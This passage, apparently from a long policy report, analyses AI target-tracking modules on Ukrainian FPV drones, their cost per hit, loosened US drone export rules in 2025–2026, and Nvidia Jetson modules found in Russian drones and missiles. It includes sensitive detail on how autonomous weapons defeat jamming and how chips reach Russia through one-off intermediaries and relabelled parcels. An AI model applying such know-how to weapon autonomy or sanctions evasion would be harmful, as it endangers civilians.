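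The 43% success rate may also overstate the drones' effectiveness. The vast majority of his team's targets had already been hit by a mortar or a dropped munition, and a disabled vehicle is easier to hit because it can't move. His team also declined missions that it knew would fail because of weather, faults or interference. When he counts those as failures, the rate falls to between 20 and 30%, which implies that the team declined between 30% and just over half of its requests.

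His list of causes allows a rough estimate of how much a module could have helped this team. Enemy jamming caused 31% of sorties to fail. Ukraine's own jamming accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%. In about 10%, the drone reached the target but the warhead didn't explode. Another 43% succeeded, which leaves around 10% for crashes, dead batteries and misses.

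A module can't repair a warhead. Suppose it had saved every one of the 37% of sorties lost to radio trouble, and those drones had then exploded as often as the others that reached their targets, which is 43 times out of 53. The team's hit rate would have risen to

$$43\% + 37\% \times \frac{43}{53} \approx 73\%.$$

Bondar's 70 to 80% is therefore close to the best rate Jajcay's team could have achieved with a jamming-proof module. A real module would do worse, because some jammers cut the link before the pilot has found a target to mark. If it saved half of the sorties lost to jamming, the rate would be about 58%.

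The maker of the TFL-1 claims a larger effect. In September 2025 Azhnyuk said that the module had made strikes two to four times as effective in the brigades that used it, as Litnarovych reported for United24 Media, a government-backed outlet. He gave no baseline or number of launches. Because a hit rate can't exceed 100%, a unit could quadruple its rate only if it hit no more than 25% of the time without the module, and double it only if it hit no more than 50% of the time. Jajcay's team would have had to reach 86% to double its rate.

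A front-line unit testing the TFL-1 hit its target on all of its first ten launches, according to Le Monde reporting summarised by RBC-Ukraine. The module steered the drone over the final 400 to 500 metres, and a soldier who took part said it could follow a moving target from 400 metres. Ten launches are too few to establish the hit rate, since a module that hits 75% of the time would still hit ten out of ten in about one trial in 18. The press would also have been less likely to report the result if the unit had hit only six times.

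Combat records have a further bias that tests don't. When the link drops after the lock, the pilot can't see whether the drone hit unless another drone is watching. An explosion on a truck is easier to confirm than a miss in a field, so a unit that leaves out its unconfirmed flights will probably report too high a hit rate. Counts of visible damage also leave out misses. Analysts assessed 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by Ukrainian mid-range drones, which fly 30 to 200 km and use AI guidance to home in on targets, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Those 130 hits could have come from 200 launches or from 2,000.

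### The cost-per-hit result

Jajcay puts the materiel for one sortie at about 500 dollars, close to the price of Vyriy's drone. The table uses that figure to calculate the cost per hit for the unmodified drone, for one with a 100-dollar module (the top of the reported range), and for one with a kit at the average price in the Auterion contract. Modified and unmodified drones will have different hit rates, so the relevant comparison is between costs in different rows.

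| Hit rate | Unmodified drone | With $100 module | With $1,515 kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $6,000 | $20,150 |
| 20% | $2,500 | $3,000 | $10,075 |
| 43% | $1,163 | $1,395 | $4,686 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,200 | $4,030 |
| 58% | $862 | $1,034 | $3,474 |
| 70% | $714 | $857 | $2,879 |
| 80% | $625 | $750 | $2,519 |

On Bondar's numbers, a crew whose hit rate rises from 10% to 70% with the cheap module cuts its cost per hit from $5,000 to $857. For Jajcay's team, even a rise from 43% to 70% would cut the cost by only about a quarter, from $1,163 to $857, and a rise to 58% would cut it by 11%. The module breaks even for his team at a hit rate of about 52%, which the team would reach if the module saved 29% of the drones lost to radio trouble. Below that rate, his unit would have done better to buy more drones without the module.

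The expensive kit is harder to justify on a 500-dollar drone than on an interceptor. It quadruples the price of each small drone, so with a hit rate of 75% it pays off only if crews hit less than about 19% of the time without it. On an interceptor that costs 2,500 dollars, a hypothetical but plausible price, the kit would need to raise the hit rate by a factor of only 1.6. This difference is a reason to think RBC-Ukraine's account of the order is at least partly right.

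For drones already in storage, the owner pays only for the module. If it raises the hit rate from 43% to 58%, each extra hit costs about 670 dollars, compared with 1,163 dollars for a hit from newly bought drones without the module. With Bondar's middle figures, a rise from 15% to 75%, each extra hit costs under 170 dollars.

Jajcay found that a quarter of his team's drones could not take off because of faults. If the team had to write off all of those, every figure in the table would rise by a third, but the same option would still be cheaper. His more serious objection is that a mortar could have reached most of his targets with shells that cost less than 100 dollars each. Even when a module makes an FPV drone the cheapest drone for a job, a mortar crew may be able to do it for less.

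The formula also omits a benefit of the modules, which let a crew accept missions it would otherwise refuse because of jamming. Those missions are harder than average, so the unit's hit rate may fall even as its number of hits rises. The modules also change training. Jajcay describes a basic course of about five weeks, after which pilots still needed practice at the front, while Bondar's interviewees taught soldiers to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

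### Lost locks, weather and the cable

Tracking software steers by the camera image, so it fails when the camera can't see the target clearly. Fog, rain and snow ground the drone or obscure its camera's view. In a Ukrainian winter it is dark for 14 hours a day, and Jajcay found that drones with night vision cost twice as much as the basic model and were scarce. The software can also lose its lock on a truck that drives behind a building or into trees, and if the drone has already lost its link to the pilot, the pilot can't mark the truck again. Bondar also lists camouflage and fast-moving targets among the problems that have slowed deployment.

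A tracking module will hit whatever the pilot marks, even if it is a decoy such as a plywood howitzer. Bondar reports that software which recognises types of equipment can sometimes identify decoys and camouflaged equipment that fool a person, but its makers have to keep retraining it on new footage as the enemy changes its methods. Nets over roads and metal cages on vehicles stop drones with tracking modules about as well as those without.

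Trench Art, an American newsletter on the war, replied that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that AI terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem, first on FPV drones in 2025 and then on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Some front-line accounts fit this. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, describes a strike about 20 km from the launch point in which the drone stayed locked on its target despite a spotty link.

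By September 2026, 70% of the drones used by the Ukrainian National Guard trailed a fibre-optic cable, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). A drone controlled by cable has no radio link to jam, so it has little need of a target-tracking module. The market for modules in the Guard is therefore at most the remaining 30% of its drones.

In 2025, 10 km of cable doubled the price of a drone, so it had to double the hit rate to pay for itself, while a 100-dollar module had to raise it by only a fifth. The cable also snags on obstacles and keeps the pilot from circling. The Guard may have paid for it because the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, can change his mind, and sees whether he hit. It also works where jamming starts long before the target comes into view. If modules gave most units the 70 to 80% hit rate in the CSIS study, the cable would be hard to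 justify at that price. But the Guard is only one force, and its sector and suppliers may also have pushed it toward cable. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), published that same month by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, took the middle position that AI helps drones navigate and find targets under jamming but can't yet fully replace the operator.

### Which export rules applied

The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company, sold the TFL-1 to Ukrainian units and drone makers, so the finished kit crossed no border on its way to the front, but its parts did. Bondar names China's ban on selling key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine as one of the pressures that shaped the Ukrainian industry. The ban has been evaded or does not cover everything. In December 2026 the company's communications director, Iryna Suprunyuk, told Militarnyi that dependence on Chinese components was still critical.

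The Fourth Law plans to make its own thermal sensors in the Netherlands and the United States, with the first products due in 2027 and a later target of millions a year. In October 2026 it also signed a memorandum with Performance Drone Works, an American company, to explore making its thermal cameras in the United States. Militarnyi's *The Fourth Law Attracts Axon Investment to Advance AI Drone Solutions* reports that it has taken investment from Axon, an American technology group. The sensors will face tighter rules than the tracking computer, because the Wassenaar and US lists control thermal sensors and cameras by their performance. The lists have no comparable entry for a day-only module built around an ordinary camera. The Fourth Law also wants to sell sensors to car makers and robotics companies, which would put the same parts into a large civilian trade.

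Auterion's kits went from one ally to another. The order's licensing details do not appear to be public, so how the rules applied has to be inferred. American rules generally let the Pentagon send military aid to another government, directly or through a contractor, without the licence a private sale would need. If that applied here, the decision to give the aid served as the check on the transfer. In a private sale, a kit made for armed drones would probably need a licence as a specially designed part. Kits shipped from Germany would fall under German and EU rules instead.

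The main American end-use rule for drones wouldn't have stopped such a sale, because Ukraine isn't one of its listed countries. The drones themselves are no easier to control. An FPV drone without explosives can't fly long enough to meet the endurance thresholds in the American entry for civil drones. Once armed, it is a weapon and falls under the munitions lists whatever its range, but in Ukraine the arming happens in a workshop near the front.

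### Capture and copying

Ukraine will lose some modules intact to Russian forces, and export rules do not cover equipment captured in battle. If Jajcay's rate of unexploded hits is typical, 100,000 drones with modules would leave about 10,000 on or beside Russian positions, not counting those that crash on the way.

Ukrainian makers rely on their own locks. VGI-9 requires a PIN code before each mission, so anyone who captures it can't use the targeting function without the code. Makers also encrypt the software. Bondar found that an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks but needs much longer to produce equivalent software. She doesn't say how much longer, and her assessment comes from interviews with the industry that sells the encryption.

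Encryption protects less than it might because much of how a module works is public knowledge. Ukrainian engineers start from open-source vision software and train small models on battlefield footage, and Russian engineers can do the same with their own side's footage. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank sceptical of claims about AI drones on either side, reported in June 2025 that Russia already had its own target-homing drone, the Tyuvik, in serial production. By June 2026 Bondar and Mande judged that Russia had come closest to full autonomy, with the V2U, a drone that carries an Nvidia computer. Russian engineers would still learn from a captured TFL-1 how far away it can lock on and which conditions disrupt its tracking, which would help them design a defence.

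### AeroVironment's kit for its own drones

The American manufacturer AeroVironment sells an Autonomy Retrofit Kit that attaches to its small fixed-wing drones, such as the Puma 3AE and Puma LE, as a "quick-connect payload", according to Reim's *AeroVironment Unveils Autonomy Retrofits For Small, Fixed-Wing UAVs*. The Puma is a reconnaissance drone and carries no warhead, so the cost-per-hit formula doesn't apply. The company says the kit could let one drone fly autonomously or several work together.

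If the kit's second function, collaboration, counts as swarming, the kit belongs on the US Munitions List, even though the aircraft it plugs into carries only cameras. The TFL-1, which steers an armed drone into a truck, has no such function, so another entry would have to cover it.

AeroVironment makes both the kit and the Puma, so officials can compare an order for kits with the number of Pumas the buyer owns. They have no such record for FPV drones, which come from more than 200 manufacturers and are often assembled from hobby parts.

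## The loosening of US drone export rules in 2025 and 2026

To increase foreign sales of American drones, the United States loosened its export rules for complete drones. The State Department moved first, in September 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed with rules in January and August 2026. Once officials were no longer concerned about the airframe, they had to decide which parts of a drone were still worth controlling.

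### Large drones reviewed like fighters

The MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, can carry about 1.7 tonnes for well over 1,000 km. That makes it a Category I system under the MTCR, so its export faced a strong presumption of denial. An F-16 can carry several times as much, but the regime doesn't cover it because it has a pilot aboard. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department now judges drone sales case by case under the Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, which covers US arms sales in general.

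The first Trump administration had already partly loosened the rules in July 2020, when it decided to treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as drones below that speed. BIS added the change to its licensing procedures in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it.

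The speed limit roughly separated drones from cruise missiles, which the MTCR puts in the same class. Most jet-powered cruise missiles fly at 800 km/h or more, though a slow propeller drone can also fly one way into a target. State's 2025 announcement treats drones like fighters and doesn't mention speed, which should help the makers of fast jet drones. Al-Monitor (2025), carrying a Reuters report, names Kratos and Anduril as beneficiaries alongside General Atomics, which makes the Reaper. Kratos's Valkyrie, a jet drone meant to accompany fighters, cruises at nearly 900 km/h.

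Without a speed limit in the rules, the State Department has to decide for each sale whether a fast uncrewed jet is an aircraft or a missile. China's converted J-6, a fighter that may fly like a cruise missile, would be hard to classify.

The first large sale expected was to Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025. Reuters also expected the United Arab Emirates and some Eastern European countries to benefit. But the new reading of the MTCR addresses only the presumption of denial, and such sales have faced other obstacles. After the 2020 change, the Emirates agreed to buy 18 MQ-9s in a package with F-35 fighters, but suspended the talks in December 2021 over the conditions Washington attached. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, notes that the United States had also withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that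 Russia would capture the technology.

The text of the Missile Technology Control Regime is unchanged. A Reaper is still a Category I system, and the other 34 partners don't have to follow the American reading. The announcement does narrow a gap in how the United States treats conversions, because State would now review the crewed and uncrewed versions of an old fighter similarly. The announcement concerns drones. State could extend the same logic to a kit for flying a fighter without a pilot by treating the kit as another fighter upgrade, but it has not said that it will.

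### The January 2026 rule

In June 2025 President Trump ordered several departments to make it easier to export American civil drones. BIS responded with an interim rule that took effect on 20 January 2026. Until then, an American company needed a licence or a licence exception to export any drone in entry 9A012 to any country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The rule let companies export drones that fly for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It also made a licence exception available for cargo and crop-spraying drones going to close allies, provided that the exporter reports the sales.

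BIS estimated that the January rule would reduce licence applications by 30 a year, a small number for a rule that officials presented as support for a national industry. Perhaps few American companies were trying to sell such drones abroad, or perhaps the paperwork had put them off trying. Only the second explanation supports the claim that export controls were costing them business.

### Three hours and 300 kilometres

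The final rule took effect on 13 August 2026 and went much further. BIS raised the endurance threshold for its national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. It also dropped the wind test, under which the entry covered a drone with 30 to 60 minutes' endurance only if it could take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. The table shows how licence requirements changed for civil drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and carry no sensitive sensors. "Needs a licence" means that a licence is required for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The table leaves out licence exceptions.

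| Endurance and range | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January 2026 | From 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Outside 9A012 | Outside 9A012 | Inside 9A012, no licence for most countries |
| 30 to 60 minutes, passes wind test | Needs a licence | No licence for most Wassenaar members | No licence for most countries |
| 1 to 3 hours, under 300 km | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | No licence for most countries |
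| 3 hours or more, or 300 km or more | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

BIS kept the 300 km range limit, which applies whatever the payload. A drone that cruises faster than 100 km/h reaches that limit before the three-hour endurance limit. At 150 km/h, it covers 300 km in two hours. The endurance limit therefore matters mainly for slow multicopters, and the range limit for fixed-wing drones.

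The entry does not limit payload for drones that fall below both limits. An American company could now sell a civil cargo drone that carries 200 kg for 250 km to most of the world without a licence. That is far enough to reach Taipei from China's Longtian airfield. Once the drone is delivered, its owner can add an autonomy kit to it, as with any other drone already in stock.

BIS also lifted most export controls on software and technical know-how for drones below the thresholds. It kept its anti-terrorism controls, which still block exports to Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria, according to Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm. The newly freed drones and their software also need a licence if they are going to military users, or for military uses, in certain other countries, which the firm lists as Myanmar, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Armies in countries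 on neither list can buy a civil drone that can fly for two hours on the same terms as civilians, unless some other sanction or embargo applies.

The rule is slightly tighter than before for the smallest drones. The old entry covered only drones that could fly for at least 30 minutes, while the new lower tier has no minimum flight time and covers any drone designed to fly beyond the operator's sight. Wilson Sonsini points out that many of these drones previously fell under minor entries or none. Unarmed FPV drones, for example, flew too briefly for the old entry. The new tier covers American-made ones, so the restriction on military buyers in China now applies to them.

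### Sensitive parts on cheap drones

Under the looser rules, a drone that flies for ten minutes still needs a licence for nearly every country if it carries certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation units, all of which the lists define by performance. BIS explained, in a passage quoted by Steptoe, that adversaries could otherwise get this equipment by buying "inexpensive, low-endurance drones that have high-performance, easily-removable payloads".

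BIS was therefore willing to control a part separately from its platform, and to let the part determine how it treated the platform. It was worried about someone removing a good part from a cheap drone, whereas an autonomy kit adds parts to an existing weapon or vehicle. A thermal camera removed from a licence-free quadcopter could go into a tracking module for drones already in a warehouse.

The exception does not describe tracking modules that use an ordinary daylight camera and derive their value from software. A buyer in most countries could order several thousand cheap drones with built-in tracking modules and move the modules to other drones, much as BIS feared buyers would do with cameras.

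President Trump made a similar distinction in import policy on the same day. He imposed a 25% tariff on foreign drones of up to 25 kg, but a 100% tariff on those with thermal imagers and on certain key components, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Department had found that American manufacturers rely heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries.

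China had already started to use that dependence. On 5 August it began a strict case-by-case review of exports to the United States of listed drones and their key components (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026). In October it revised its drone controls for all destinations, with a three-hour endurance threshold like the American one. Chen reports in the state-run Global Times that the revision tightened controls on some riskier items and eased them on products now common in civilian use (*China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026).

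### One tracking module under the old and new rules

Suppose an American company makes a target-tracking module like the Ukrainian ones, with a daylight camera and a small general-purpose computer. The module doesn't communicate with other drones, and it is for a quadcopter that flies for 45 minutes and can handle strong wind.

Entry 9A012 has never covered the kit's hardware. Its equipment provisions cover only equipment for converting crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones and engines for flight above about 15 km. Chip rules aside, the company can usually ship the hardware without a licence, as it could in 2025.

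Separate entries cover software specially designed or modified to operate a drone in 9A012. Before August, this software needed a licence or an exception for all but three countries. The January rule let the 45-minute drone go to most Wassenaar members without a licence, but BIS didn't lift the national security control on its software until August, according to the list of changes in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026). For nearly seven months, the company could apparently ship the complete drone to Poland freely but needed a licence or an exception to email the tracking software there. The software now needs neither for most countries.

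If the company writes the same software for a 25-minute FPV drone, the August rule tightens controls instead. The code was previously outside the main drone entries, but it is now on the control list because the drone is. Sales to most countries still need no licence, but a sale to a military buyer in China does, and foreign manufacturers may have to count the code when working out whether American re-export rules apply to their own products.

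These answers assume that the drone is civil. In its guidance on when a drone is military, BIS said a company should check a drone against 9A610, the stricter entry for military aircraft, if it designs or changes the drone for a military customer and adds "at least one feature or capability", however minor, that a civil version would not have. BIS gave reconnaissance, surveillance and combat support as examples of military capability, but did not limit it to these.

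Consumer drones already follow objects to film cyclists and skiers, so this ability is not military in itself. Steering into the object is harder to explain as a civil function. A module built only to do that would probably count as a part specially designed for a military drone, and would need a licence for export to most countries. The civil and military versions may differ only in a few lines of code that set how close the drone comes. BIS did ease controls on some minor parts for military drones, including propellers, cables, chargers and "controllers". A module maker might claim that its product is a controller, but the other items on the list, such as carrying cases and docks, suggest that BIS meant handheld controllers.

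Classifying the strike module as military would also give American officials some control over foreign platforms. Steptoe notes that one entry covers foreign-made military goods that contain more than a set share of American military parts. A European manufacturer that builds the module into its own drone might therefore need American permission to resell the drone.

The US Munitions List, in the eCFR, covers drones that are armed or specially designed to deliver munitions. Most parts specially designed for such drones still fall under Commerce's military entry. The exceptions include fire control computers and units that connect an aircraft to its weapons, which are on the Munitions List whether or not they were specially designed for a listed aircraft. A module that only steers probably fits neither description, but one that also controls when the warhead detonates comes much closer.

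Swarming would put the company's module on the Munitions List, which covers drone flight control systems with "swarming capability". This means that the drones interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt to changes around them in real time. For armed drones, the definition also mentions coordinating targets. Light show drones fly in formation but usually follow preprogrammed paths, so they fall short of the definition. Two attack drones that divide a pair of target trucks between themselves probably meet it. This entry has no "specially designed" test and no endurance threshold, so neither BIS rule affected it. If the company later sent its customers an update that let their modules share targets, the update would need State Department approval even though the original sale had not.

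### The conversion clause after August

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have left the conversion clause, which covers kits for turning crewed aircraft into drones, unchanged. Fox goes through the August changes paragraph by paragraph and lists none to this clause. BIS's official correction two weeks later, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), fixed a single typographical error.

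The clause applies to kits that produce a drone "controlled by 9A012.a", which means any drone in that paragraph, including the lower tier that most countries can now buy freely. The higher thresholds therefore did not narrow the clause, which now covers slightly more aircraft because the lower tier no longer has a minimum endurance.

For some battery-powered aircraft, US export rules are now stricter on conversion kits than on complete drones. Pipistrel's Velis Electro, a two-seat trainer certified in Europe in 2020, flies for about 50 minutes. Since August, an American company has been able to sell an uncrewed aircraft of that type to most countries without a licence, but not a kit to convert the crewed version.

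Regulators could reasonably treat a kit more strictly than a finished drone. An official can measure how far a finished drone flies, but a kit's range depends on the aircraft it is installed in. Flight controls developed for a small electric trainer could also give a developer a good start on controls for a larger aircraft. And a buyer who only wants a short-range drone can buy one, so he has no reason to convert an aircraft.

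### Rival suppliers and a shared norm

BIS defended the August rule mainly on the grounds of foreign availability, the argument that a control is useless if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), BIS found that the know-how for drones that fly for an hour or more is now widespread, because universities teach it and open-source communities share it. By this reasoning, licensing burdened American companies without preventing anyone from getting drones. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) adds that the old rules gave foreign partners a reason to buy from America's competitors.

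Ukraine's FPV industry supports BIS's position on small drones. Long endurance alone has been within reach of amateurs since at least August 2003, when the American model-maker Maynard Hill and his team flew a petrol-powered model aircraft weighing about 5 kg from Newfoundland to Ireland in under 39 hours.

The case for selling large drones is more about competition from other suppliers. An American official told Reuters that the new policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The United States had refused to sell Reapers to Saudi Arabia, which got armed drones anyway by buying China's Wing Loong II and, in 2023, ordering Turkey's Akinci. The Wing Loong II carries about 480 kg, just under the Category I threshold. The Akinci carries more than a tonne, and Turkey is an MTCR partner.

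CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes the State Department's September change as modest, argues that spreading American drones and missiles to chosen countries is "part of the solution", and calls for a more radical reform of the presumption of denial. The Mitchell Institute, the think tank that produced the J-6 counts, has also argued for easier drone exports to allies. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defended the 2020 change on legal and historical grounds. Its argument was that the partners wrote the rule to stop the spread of nuclear delivery systems, and many drones that meet the rule's definition pose no such threat.

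Senator Bob Menendez, then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, called the 2020 change reckless and warned that it would put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. Arms control analysts worry more broadly about how other governments will use the precedent. The MTCR has no penalties, and it works only as long as each partner gives up sales in the expectation that the others will too. If the United States can decide by itself that a Category I drone is a kind of fighter, Russia, which is also a partner, can say the same about its own drones. The State Department says that the regime remains important to American policy and that its reviews will still guard against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

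Turkey's Akinci sales weaken the critics' case on large reusable drones, because the norm against exporting them was already failing before September 2025. The critics have a stronger case on cruise missiles, where the presumption of denial still has some force. An argument for loosening controls on drones can also be used for cruise missiles, because a jet that can either fly home or crash into a building fits both categories. For such jets, the 2020 speed limit was a stronger safeguard than the announcement that followed it.

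Looser export rules could also reduce demand for conversions, at least among friendly governments. A country that can buy Reapers has little reason to put an autopilot in a fifty-year-old fighter. Countries that Washington still refuses have the same old aircraft, and may find it easier to get help converting them if other suppliers also relax their rules. The Washington Institute noted that it was unclear whether the United States would set out principles for which drones it will sell and to whom. Without such principles, other MTCR partners can judge the American standard only by the sales that Washington approves.

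## Nvidia modules in Russian drones, and the limits of chip controls

The August 2026 rule changed which complete drones need an export licence but left the rules for the chips that run a drone's software unchanged. BIS controls those chips under separate entries, written mainly with data centres in mind.

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers, flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software aboard the drone had picked its final target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing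 civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

### What investigators found in the wreckage

Ukrainian investigators examined that drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report by an independent Russian news outlet, lists their evidence. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia edge module (a small computer that runs AI models on the device itself). The module was unencrypted, so the investigators could read its stored terrain images and its code, which showed the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise. They think the fatal drone was heading for propane tanks.

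The missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates without a radio. The terrain images suggest a use for a Jetson on such a drone, contrary to what DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues. A drone can hold its course by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures, even when jammers block satellite signals. The list of object types is better evidence, since a drone doesn't need to recognise a propane tank to navigate.

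The code shows only what the drone could do, and nobody observed which object the software had selected when the drone hit the wall. The Times photographed the modules from two Molniyas, but its article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people, so the account of that drone depends on Ukrainian officials. Their account has some support from before the strike. On 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya with a camera, an onboard computer and no control antenna.

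If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. On the Ukrainian FPV drones with tracking modules, the pilot makes both choices. Russian drones hit petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, according to the city's acting mayor, but nobody has said how many of those drones chose their own targets, so the system's hit rate can't be calculated from these strikes. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them.

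The Times sent its photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. The company said it doesn't sell the modules in Russia, but resellers offer them widely and it can't track each device after the sale. A year earlier, after a similar find, Nvidia had told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any Jetson distributor that broke US export controls. That threat might influence an authorised distributor, but not a trader who buys fifty modules from a web shop, because the trader has no supply contract to lose.

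### The same module in three other weapons

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, was the first of these weapons in which Ukrainian investigators reported an Nvidia Jetson Orin. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence agency as saying that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. Its computer, the Chinese Leetop A203, is built around the Nvidia module. The V2U has a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and carries up to 3.5 kg, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). On some flights, a person picked the target and the software steered only the last stretch.

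Later that month the agency published a list of the components in a Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces had shot down near Sumy. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone, and Russia had already launched thousands of them at fixed coordinates. This version, the MS001, had a camera and a Jetson that compared the picture with stored models of targets. The agency's database entry, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the Jetson as a "Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit", the boxed version that Nvidia sells to students and hobbyists. GFreeman's *NVIDIA Unveils New Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* reports that the company halved the kit's price to 249 dollars in December 2024.

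In August 2026 the agency found another Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) concludes only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. Markings on the module date it to March 2025, no more than 17 months before Ukrainian specialists announced the find. The supply route was therefore still delivering fairly new modules three years after the West had cut Russia off.

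The V2U and the S-71M are new designs, but the Shahed and the Molniya are autonomy retrofits. Russia was already building both airframes in large numbers when it added a camera, a computer and software.

Nine of the 6,377 component records in the agency's database in mid-November 2026 named Nvidia as the manufacturer, according to Jackson (2026), *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. Those nine records cover seven kinds of weapon, including the Lancet attack drone but not yet the Molniya. Each record describes a type of part found in a type of weapon, so one record can stand for a single module or thousands, and nobody outside Russia knows how many Jetsons its forces use.

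### How the modules reach Russia

The United States restricts sales of the Jetson to Russia, although several reports on these finds describe it as free of export controls. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026), for example, says the United States controls AI accelerators but not hardware that runs models locally. That is right for a sale to Germany or Thailand, but since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send Russia anything on the Commerce Control List, and it refuses nearly all applications. The list includes a minor entry, 3A991, for chips that perform 8 trillion operations a second or more, and every Jetson Orin exceeds that threshold. The European Union has banned similar exports.

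Russian companies have nevertheless bought more than 108 million dollars' worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Finnish public broadcaster Yle published that figure on 5 December 2026, using customs records. *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the goods passed through more than 300 intermediary companies in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland. Most of the products were already under American or European sanctions when the intermediaries shipped them.

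That works out at about 23 million dollars a year, or 360,000 dollars per intermediary. TechSpot cites an earlier estimate by US investigators that 17 million dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware reached Russia in 2023, which is of the same order. The Yle total covers all Nvidia products, and Jetsons may be a small part of it, but they are cheap enough for a small part to matter. If 1% of the total went on modules at 500 dollars each, it bought about 2,160 of them.

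Most of the 300 companies exported Nvidia products to Russia only once, according to *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026). This makes blacklists less effective, because officials usually need months to find a diverted shipment, identify the seller and list it. By then, a seller that never meant to ship again has no further exports to block.

China is the most important link in the supply chain. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through it. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* notes that the Jetson the Times photographed sat on a circuit board marked "Made in China". Some of Nvidia's own kits also come from China. A government buyer complained on the company's developer forum that a larger Orin kit had China as its country of origin. A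 module can therefore go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese reseller and on to Russia without passing through American or European customs. American law still applies to the module because it was designed in America, but Chinese officials control the border it crosses. President Zelensky has implied that China limits drone sales to Ukraine but not to Russia, the Institute for the Study of War reports.

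### The high-priority list and its results

The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom maintain a Common High Priority List of about fifty customs codes for the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. Processors and other integrated circuits are in the top tier. Banks, shippers and customs officers in third countries can use the list to decide which consignments to question, and EU exporters must include a contract clause forbidding resale of these goods to Russia. The list identifies goods by customs code, but a chip and a boxed computer containing it may fall under different codes, and a smuggler can declare a false one. TechSpot describes smugglers who relabel Nvidia hardware as consumer gadgets and send it in small parcels through shell companies.

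Governments have used the list to pick targets. In 2024 the Council of the EU added 27 organisations to its register of those supporting Russia's military industry, including some companies in third countries that dealt in electronic components. In January 2025 the US State Department (2025) announced another round of sanctions against evasion networks. American prosecutors have also won convictions. A court in New York sentenced Nikolay Goltsev to more than three years in prison for shipping electronics through companies in Turkey, Hong Kong and elsewhere. Some of the part numbers matched those in Russian weapons that Ukraine had captured.

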